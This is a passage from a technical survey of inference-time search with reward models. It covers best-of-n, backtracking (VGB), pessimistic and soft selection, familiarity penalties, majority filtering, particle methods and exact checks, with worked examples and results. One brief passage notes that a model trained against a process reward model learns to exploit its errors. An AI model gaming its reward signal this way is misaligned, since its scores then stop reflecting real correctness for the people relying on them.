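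Xiong and colleagues examined 100 long chains with wrong final answers and found that the position of the first error varied widely. Checking only the opening of each chain would therefore miss many of these errors.

A model's ability to repair its mistakes limits the harm from a bad selection, but it also makes the scores used in step-by-step search less reliable. DeepSeek notes that a reasoning model may later revise or contradict what it wrote at the start, which makes it harder to predict the final reward from a partial answer. A search that drops every prefix with a visible mistake will lose chains that would have recovered.

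### What reasoning systems do at inference

DeepSeek-R1 mainly relies on one long chain. On 366 problems from mathematics competitions held in 2024, it solved 61.8% with an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning, ranging from fewer than 7,000 on simple problems to more than 18,000 on the hardest. GPT-4o solved 24.7% with an average of 711 tokens. A vote among 16 GPT-4o answers barely helped, although together those answers used more tokens than the average R1 chain. DeepSeek's explanation is that independent attempts can't build on each other the way steps in a long chain can.

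Sampling chains in parallel then adds a smaller gain. On AIME 2024, a vote among 64 chains raised R1's accuracy from 79.8% to 86.7%, and at least one of the 64 chains was correct on 90.0% of problems (pass@64). The exam has 30 problems, so a perfect verifier choosing among those chains would have solved only one more problem than the vote.

DeepSeek tried process reward models and Monte Carlo tree search while developing R1 but used neither in the end. It found it hard to define steps in general reasoning and to judge whether they were correct. A model trained against a process reward model would also learn to exploit its errors, and retraining the reward model to prevent this required substantial resources.

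Tree search had other problems. Text allows far more continuations than chess does, and when DeepSeek limited how many each branch could have, the search could get stuck on mediocre solutions. The search also depended at every step on a value model that was difficult to train. As a result, DeepSeek could not get its model to keep improving through repeated rounds of search and training, as the Go program AlphaGo had.

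These were mostly failures of training. DeepSeek says that process reward models are good at choosing among finished answers and can assist a guided search, and that tree search can help at inference with a trained value model. DeepSeek's experience explains why developers turned to other methods, but it doesn't show that scoring errors compound during search. Liao and colleagues add that interest also fell because step labels are expensive and most open process reward models can process only about 4,000 tokens, while reasoning models may generate 32,000.

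Learned verifiers remain important where there is no simple way to check the final answer. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a system that writes mathematical proofs and a language model trained to verify them. Training rewards the proof writer for finding and fixing problems in its own work before finishing. With a lot of compute at inference, the system reached gold-medal scores on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and a near-perfect score on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition.

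The open systems described here rely mainly on long chains of reasoning, and use votes or learned verifiers to choose among several of them. None uses a reward model to select every step. A search found no comparable public account of how the leading closed systems of 2026 divide their compute between long chains, parallel samples and guided search.

### Small samples, short chains and familiar problems

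The evidence that reward models succeed only with few candidates is weak. Many recent tests use only 16 or 64 samples, but clear declines were rare on public answer pools, and the process reward model of Lightman and colleagues kept improving up to 1,860 samples. Their outcome reward model lost a little accuracy on the easiest fifth of problems as the sample grew, while the process reward model did not. A skeptic could also say that reward models succeed only with short chains and problems close to their training data.

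Length is a more serious concern. The verifier in SWE-Lego handled attempts of up to 100 turns, and Kim and colleagues used models that reason at length, so reward models can work on long texts. But both systems select only once, after the attempts are complete, and Liao and colleagues select only once, near the start. Their success is weak evidence about a search with hundreds of selections. Setlur and colleagues found that their verifier became less accurate at larger token budgets, though it still outperformed the method without a verifier.

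Xiong and colleagues put several problems into one prompt, which lengthened the task without making any single problem harder. Accuracy fell as they added problems. But no reward model selected the steps, so the decline reflects the base model's difficulty with long tasks. Selecting steps with a reward model might reduce or worsen that difficulty.

The third limit, familiarity, has the strongest evidence. The exam questions in Lightman and colleagues' test were new but resembled the training problems, and the researchers claim only that their model tolerates a modest change from those problems. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites a 2024 finding that process reward models typically fail to generalize to problems harder than GSM8K and MATH, and that they did worse on those harder problems than general language models prompted to criticize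 each step.

Those general models make many mistakes on difficult mathematics too. *Hard2Verify* (2025) tests whether verifiers can judge the individual steps of open-ended solutions to very hard problems. On a 100-point measure combining accuracy on right and wrong steps, the open model gpt-oss-120B scored 61.5 when it reasoned briefly and 74.6 when it reasoned at length. Combining many quick judgments from a smaller model did not bring the same improvement, perhaps because the model repeated its mistakes.

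Developers can train reward models on a wider range of problems. DeepSeekMath-V2 used extra verification compute to label increasingly difficult proofs without human graders, then trained its verifier on them. *LeanPRM* (2026) instead uses step labels from the proof checker Lean to train a verifier that reads proofs in ordinary language.

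## Search methods that limit or correct scoring errors

Developers can make a reward model's errors smaller through better training, or they can keep the same model and change the search so that the errors do less damage. Some search methods can undo an earlier choice, while others limit how much a high score can raise an answer's chance of selection.

### Letting the search go back

Rohatgi and colleagues designed a method called VGB (value-guided sampling with stochastic backtracking). Partial answers form a tree, with the empty answer at the root, a branch for every possible next step, and finished answers at the tips. Ordinary step-by-step sampling only moves away from the root, but VGB can also move back toward it by deleting the latest step.

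VGB picks each move at random, with probability proportional to the move's weight. The weight for adding a step is the base model's probability for that step times the estimated value of the new prefix. The weight for going back is the estimated value of the current prefix.

In the earlier example with the letters a, b and c, any string containing a c is unacceptable, and the estimated value is 10% too high after an a. Suppose the current prefix has a true value of v. Adding an acceptable letter raises the true value to 1.5v, because there is one fewer chance to write a c. A c has a weight of zero.

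| Move | Weight | Chance if the prefix ends in b | Chance if the prefix ends in a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a | ⅓ × 1.1 × 1.5v = 0.55v | 27% | 26% |
| Add b | ⅓ × 1.5v = 0.50v | 24% | 23% |
| Go back | v after b, 1.1v after a | 49% | 51% |

The overvaluation raises the walk's weight for stepping into prefixes ending in "a" by 10%, but it raises the weight for backing out of them by the same amount, so the two effects cancel exactly. The link between a prefix and its parent has the same weight in both directions, equal to the base model's probability of the prefix times the prefix's estimated value. In the long run, such a walk spends time at each prefix or finished answer in proportion to the total weight of its links. A finished answer has only one link, whose weight depends only on the answer's own probability and final score. If final scores are exact, the walk therefore visits finished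 answers in the target's proportions, whatever errors the intermediate scores contain.

The same rule also uses scores that arrive one step late. In the earlier example where each 1 adds to the reward, VGB backtracks from a 0 about 65% of the time and from a 1 about 41%. Alistair Sinclair and Mark Jerrum introduced a simpler version of this walk in 1989 to turn rough counts of a problem's solutions into nearly uniform samples of them.

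### What backtracking costs

A walk that goes back about half the time needs on the order of T² moves to cover T steps. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that if final scores are exact and every other estimate is within a factor κ of the truth, about κ⁴T² moves bring the walk close to the target distribution. Estimates that are off by a factor of two would raise this bound 16-fold without changing the answers the walk converges to.

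The walk may also stop at an unfinished prefix, so the basic version may need about T repeats, or T³ moves in total. Making the walk spend more time at finished answers reduces the total to about T². A 50-paragraph solution would then take roughly 2,500 moves instead of 50, and each move may require the base model to write several candidate paragraphs. This takes a lot of computation, but the number of attempts needed when sampling whole answers can grow exponentially with T.

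If the final scores are inexact, no method can be sure of reaching the target distribution. VGB still has a weaker guarantee if the ratio of estimated to true value, and its inverse, are close to 1 on average over the target's prefixes. The guarantee limits how much rarer most of the target's answers can be in VGB's output, but the limit is loose. With 100 steps and 10% errors, 90% of the target's output could be up to 58,000 times rarer than it should be. This factor grows only linearly with the number of steps, and the proof isn't optimized to make it as small as possible.

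A small average error on the base model's own prefixes is not enough for any method that relies on the scores alone. Suppose the base model writes random strings of 40 zeros and ones, and only strings that start with twenty 0s receive a reward. One of these, with a secret second half, has a reward of about 1, and the others have rewards of about a millionth each. The target produces the secret string half the time. The estimated values are exact for the first 20 symbols, but after that they do not depend on the secret half, so a search can only guess among a million possible second halves. Their average relative error is still only about one in a million, because the base model almost never starts a string with twenty 0s. Earlier examples showed that a small absolute error, or a small mean squared error on the logarithm of the value, is not enough either.

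When the errors are small compared with the base model's overall success rate, a simple remedy is to add a small constant to every score. For example, if the base model solves a problem 1% of the time and every estimate is within 0.001 of the true value, adding 0.001 to each score is enough to meet the condition for VGB's weaker guarantee. This prevents an underestimate from ruling out a good prefix. The developer needs a rough idea of the success rate, which they can get by sampling.

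### Tests of backtracking

Rohatgi and colleagues tested a practical version of VGB that stops at the first finished answer it reaches, which could bias the output. This version had a clear advantage on the task built around odd and even counts, where trained scores tend to reflect a bad choice only after the next symbol. Ordinary step-by-step sampling has to guess at each of these choices, so with ten of them it succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts. VGB can step back as soon as the next score shows that a guess was wrong. After the earliest stages of training, it found right answers in less computing time, and its advantage grew with the length of the strings, which had up to 50 symbols.

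A second task was to complete strings of correctly matched brackets. The researchers trained a small language model on strings in which 80% of the brackets were square, then gave it a prompt containing only round ones. Each method generated 3,000 completions, guided by a trained value model, with no exact check at the end.

| Method | Average steps | Right answers | Different right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
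| Base model alone | 17 | 2.8% | 43 |
| Step-by-step sampling | 17 | 58.0% | 132 |
| Best of 8 candidates for each symbol | 136 | 97.5% | 18 |
| VGB | 393 | 93.2% | 137 |
| VGB with momentum | 78 | 96.4% | 120 |

Always taking the best of eight candidates was the most accurate method, but it repeatedly produced the same few strings. VGB was nearly as accurate and far more varied. Adding momentum to VGB, which makes the walk less likely to reverse direction, cut the computation by a factor of five. But in a separate test of how closely the output matched the target, the momentum version did no better than step-by-step sampling.

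The best method depends on what the user needs. Someone who can check answers and wants only one correct completion could repeat step-by-step sampling until it succeeds, which would take about 29 steps on average, compared with about 420 for VGB.

Even for matching the target, VGB saved only a modest number of steps. On all 12 unfamiliar openings, with an exact check at the end, it matched the target pattern of opening brackets more closely than step-by-step sampling did, with an average error of 0.25 against 0.39. It used 416 steps on average, compared with 604 for sampling from the base model until it wrote a right answer, which matches the target exactly. Backtracking should save many more steps on longer strings, but the bracket test did not include any.

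The third task was to write test cases for a Python function, using a base model with 0.5 billion parameters. The mix of lengths in VGB's test cases had about 24% less error than the mix from step-by-step sampling. The mix of data types and the number of different test cases were about the same for both methods. Backtracking helps only if the scores still reflect an earlier mistake. VGB was more accurate when the value model used information from every token written so far, but this advantage disappeared when the model used only the latest token.

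Another experiment used a simple rule instead of trained scores. The base model had to write a sentence without the letter e, and the rule blocked any token containing one. Without backtracking, this produced sentences such as one about buying "two hamburgars", presumably because the model had already started the word when the rule blocked its usual ending. A language model acting as judge rated VGB's sentences as more coherent.

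These experiments support the theory, but none involved mathematical reasoning chains. Whether backtracking justifies its extra computation in such chains probably depends on whether a trained reward model's value estimates fall soon after a mistake. In the bracket task, the first mistake often came at the fourth to eighth of 17 symbols, and the average estimate fell quickly afterwards.

### Limiting how much selection can favor one answer

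In best-of-n, drawing more answers also makes selection stronger. Huang and colleagues propose a method called InferenceTimePessimism that separates the two. Pessimism here means treating a high score with suspicion when the base model rarely writes such answers. The method has four steps:

1. Draw N answers and score them.
2. Find a baseline score b such that the average amount by which answers exceed b, counting answers below b as zero, equals a chosen number β.
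3. Give each answer a weight of (score − b)/β if it scores above b, and zero otherwise.
4. Draw answers again, accept each with probability proportional to its weight, and return the first one accepted.

For example, suppose four of ten answers have scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5, and the other six each score 0.2. With β = 0.06, the baseline is 0.6. The table shows each answer's chance of selection under several settings. The last column is for soft best-of-n with λ = 10, which picks answer i with probability proportional to e^(λ · scoreᵢ).

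| Score | β = 0.01 | β = 0.06 | β = 0.2 | Soft best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100% | 50% | 34% | 65% |
| 0.8 | 0% | 33% | 29% | 24% |
| 0.7 | 0% | 17% | 24% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 14% | 1% |
| 0.2 (each of six) | 0% | 0% | 0% | under 0.1% |

A small β gives the same result as best-of-n. A larger β spreads the choice over several high-scoring answers, which protects against one overrated answer but loses some of the gain when the top score is correct.

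With rewards between 0 and 1, the pessimistic method gives no answer a weight above about 1/β, however large N is. In the earlier example, the base model is right one time in four, and one answer in 1,000 is wrong but scored above all the others. Best-of-n is only 37% accurate in that example at n = 1,000. If right answers score 0.9, the overrated ones score 1, and other wrong answers score 0, the pessimistic method with β = 0.05 and enough samples returns an overrated answer only 0.6% of the time, and drawing more samples does not raise that figure.

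Huang and colleagues prove that, leaving out constants, the method falls short of the target's true reward by at most

√(C · ε²) + β · C + ε²/β

where C is the coverage coefficient and ε² the reward model's mean squared error, as before. The second term is the cost of selecting too gently, and the third is the cost of trusting the scores too much. N does not appear, as long as it is somewhat larger than 1/β. The best β is ε/√C, which makes all three terms equal to √(C · ε²), the smallest loss that any method can guarantee.

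With ε² = 0.0001 and C = 4, that loss is about 0.02, compared with about 0.07 in the general bound for best-of-n, though it takes around 200 samples instead of 50. With C = 13,800, as in the earlier 100-step example, the bound exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing. Pessimism therefore keeps extra samples from doing harm, but it cannot make search reliable on long problems that the base model almost never solves.

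In tests with Phi-3-Mini as the base model, the method beat best-of-n in eight of 12 combinations of task and reward model. On GSM8K with the weakest reward model, it raised accuracy by 0.9% relative to the base model, while best-of-n lowered it by 5.6%. With the strongest combination, on MATH, the two methods had nearly equal gains of 41.5% and 41.7%.

Many of the differences were within the margin of error, and the comparison gave pessimism an advantage because pessimism used the best β for each case, while best-of-n always used 8,192 answers. The theory also predicts small differences, since best-of-n with a well-chosen n is already close to optimal on right-or-wrong problems.

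### Softer selection and how to tune it

Soft best-of-n also limits the influence of the top score. It picks a candidate at random when its parameter λ is zero, and approaches ordinary best-of-n as λ grows. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2026) found that this softening reduces over-optimisation, especially when the reward model is poor.

Choosing λ is difficult. Khalaf and colleagues propose the HedgeTune algorithm, which needs a set of answers with both proxy scores and true rewards. For soft best-of-n, it searches for the λ at which proxy score and true reward are uncorrelated among the selected answers. Raising λ favors higher scores more strongly, which improves the selected answers up to that point and worsens them beyond it. A similar calculation gives the best n for ordinary best-of-n. If true reward has several peaks as selection gets stronger,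 the algorithm could return a lower peak or even a low point.

Best-of-Poisson sets the number of candidates to one plus a draw from a Poisson distribution. When scores are uniformly distributed, its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the smallest possible for the same average proxy reward. It has only one setting to tune, but it doesn't make the proxy reward more reliable.

In one test, Khalaf and colleagues took 60,000 answers to a single prompt and reversed the relationship between proxy score and true reward for the top 5%. A sample of 50 almost always contains at least one of these answers. At sample sizes of about 50 and above, soft best-of-n with the best λ achieved roughly 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n. With reward models trained on partly mislabelled comparisons, well-tuned soft selection reached the peak true reward and avoided the fall that came with larger samples.

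These results show what is possible when a developer knows the true reward of enough answers to set λ. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting these rewards once, from a stronger but more expensive judge. The chosen λ is then only as good as that judge, and it may not suit a new base model or harder problems. If a higher proxy reward always means a lower true reward, the best λ is zero, so the reward model adds nothing.

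### Penalising unfamiliar answers

InferenceTimePessimism and soft best-of-n treat two answers with the same score alike, even if one is far more unusual. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, argue that limiting selection in this way is too conservative because it also makes unusual answers that are better less likely to be chosen. Their alternative, called caution, lowers the scores of individual answers that look unfamiliar.

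To measure how familiar an answer is, the method trains a small network on ordinary answers from the base model to predict the reward model's internal representation of them. The network's prediction error is larger for unfamiliar answers, so the method subtracts this error from each answer's score as a penalty and returns the answer with the highest result. Reinforcement learning researchers have long used the same kind of error for the opposite purpose, to reward an agent for exploring new situations.

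Yu, Wu and Block used a base model with 3 billion parameters and trained the network only on GSM8K problems. The table shows accuracy when choosing among 512 answers. The figures in brackets are the highest accuracy reached with any number of answers. BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, many of them outside mathematics.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
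|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 71.5% (79.3%) | 8.5% (11.5%) | 1.7% (17.3%) |
| Familiarity alone | 80.3% (81.3%) | 11.9% (13.6%) | 22.1% (22.9%) |
| Both combined | 81.1% (82.6%) | 10.1% (12.3%) | 11.0% (18.5%) |

Caution prevented most of the decline on GSM8K and raised the peak by about three points. On the two harder sets, however, ignoring the reward model worked better than combining it with the penalty. The method therefore limited the damage there without making the reward model's scores useful. The same reward model had also done harm on GSM8K in Huang and colleagues' tests, so caution would probably help less with a stronger one.

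Part of the improvement may come from formatting. In the paper's main example, the reward model scored highest a long, wrong solution that also ignored the required answer format, while caution selected a short, correct one that followed the format. Familiarity is a good sign of correctness when the base model usually writes sound answers. But on a problem the base model solves once in 1,000 attempts, a correct solution may also be unfamiliar, and the penalty for unfamiliarity could rule it out.

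Larger versions of the network predicted the reward model's representations about twice as accurately but led to slightly worse selections, because they were also accurate on unfamiliar answers. Replacing the reward model's representations with those of a random network removed most of the benefit, and final accuracy on GSM8K was at most 74.9%.

### Keeping only answers that recur

When many solutions can reach the same final answer, a search can also limit scoring errors by checking how often each answer appears. *Best-of-Majority* (Di, Ji and colleagues, 2026) first discards answers that appear rarely in the sample, then returns the k remaining answers with the highest scores. In the earlier cookie example, the reward model overrated the only solution that reached 3. Requiring at least two solutions per answer removes 3, and the highest-scoring answer left is 6, which is correct even though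 5 is more common.

This works because a reward model with a small average error cannot be badly wrong about a common answer. Suppose the reward model's mean squared error over the base model's outputs is ε², and an answer makes up a fraction q of those outputs. Then q times the squared error on that answer cannot exceed ε², so the error is at most ε/√q. With ε² = 0.0001, the score of an answer that appears a quarter of the time is off by at most 0.02, but the score of one that appears once in 10,000 attempts could be off by 1.

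Di and colleagues assume a single best answer, so C is one divided by that answer's frequency. They prove that the loss is at most about √(C · ε²/k), plus the reward model's error on the best answer. About C samples are enough, apart from a logarithmic factor, and more samples do no harm. Once n exceeds C, the worst-case loss of best-of-n is at least about √(n · ε²/k), so it grows with n. Majority voting can fail however large the sample is, even when a perfect reward model weights the votes.

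Best-of-majority outperformed both methods in Di and colleagues' mathematics experiments, possibly because it discards rare answers. Li and colleagues found that the highest-scoring wrong solutions usually had rare final answers. But the method also discards correct answers that are rare. Developers can lower the cut-off for hard problems, but that also lets rare mistakes through. The method also needs answers that repeat, so it doesn't work for essays or written proofs.

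### Sampling many partial solutions at once

These whole-answer methods select once, after the solutions are complete. Particle methods, also known as sequential Monte Carlo, apply softer selection to partial solutions, or prefixes. They keep a population of prefixes, extend each by one step, then draw a new population at random in proportion to weights based on the scores. A high-scoring prefix may be copied several times, and a low-scoring one may disappear.

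Suppose four prefixes have weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. A beam search that keeps two would always drop the last two. Drawing four times in proportion to the weights gives the lowest-weighted prefix a 34% chance of surviving. If that prefix is the only correct one, sampling does better than beam search but still loses it about two times in three.

One way to set the weights is to divide each prefix's new score by its score one step earlier. Along a complete chain, these ratios multiply to the final score divided by the first one, so errors in the scores between them cancel out, much as in VGB. The cancellation is reliable only with a large population, because in a small one chance alone removes variety. With 16 prefixes and scores that carry no information, all survivors would usually descend from a single prefix after about 30 steps. Ordinary particle methods cannot recover prefixes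 they have dropped.

Khalaf and colleagues describe one such method for reasoning models as similar to soft best-of-n applied at each step. Rohatgi and colleagues cite work by Isha Puri and colleagues (2025) as evidence that sampling works better than always taking the maximum when process reward models are imperfect. They also note that particle methods generally lack guarantees with limited compute, and that it is an open question whether these methods can match VGB's guarantees.

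### Exact checks at the end

An exact final check limits the harm that scoring errors can do. If a proof checker examines every finished proof, a reward model's errors can misdirect the search, wasting compute or leaving it without an answer, but they can't make an invalid proof pass.

The compute needed can still grow exponentially with length. In the earlier survival calculation, with a 98% chance of staying on a right path at each step, a developer would need an average of about 57 searches of 200 steps to get one success. At 95% per step, the average would be about 28,500. Backtracking helps most here, because under VGB's assumptions the compute grows only as a power of T.

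A search can also fail permanently if the reward model gives a score of zero to a prefix that every right answer shares, because neither VGB nor ordinary step-by-step sampling would ever enter that branch. Adding a small constant to every score lets the search reach it, but the search then spends more time on bad branches.

An exact check doesn't prevent drift either. Rohatgi and colleagues used one in their letter-string and Python experiments, and step-by-step sampling still produced a skewed mix of correct answers.

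A proof checker guarantees only that a proof establishes a formal statement, not that the statement expresses the question someone meant to ask. If a language model also translates the question into formal language, a mistranslation can lead to a valid proof of the wrong claim.
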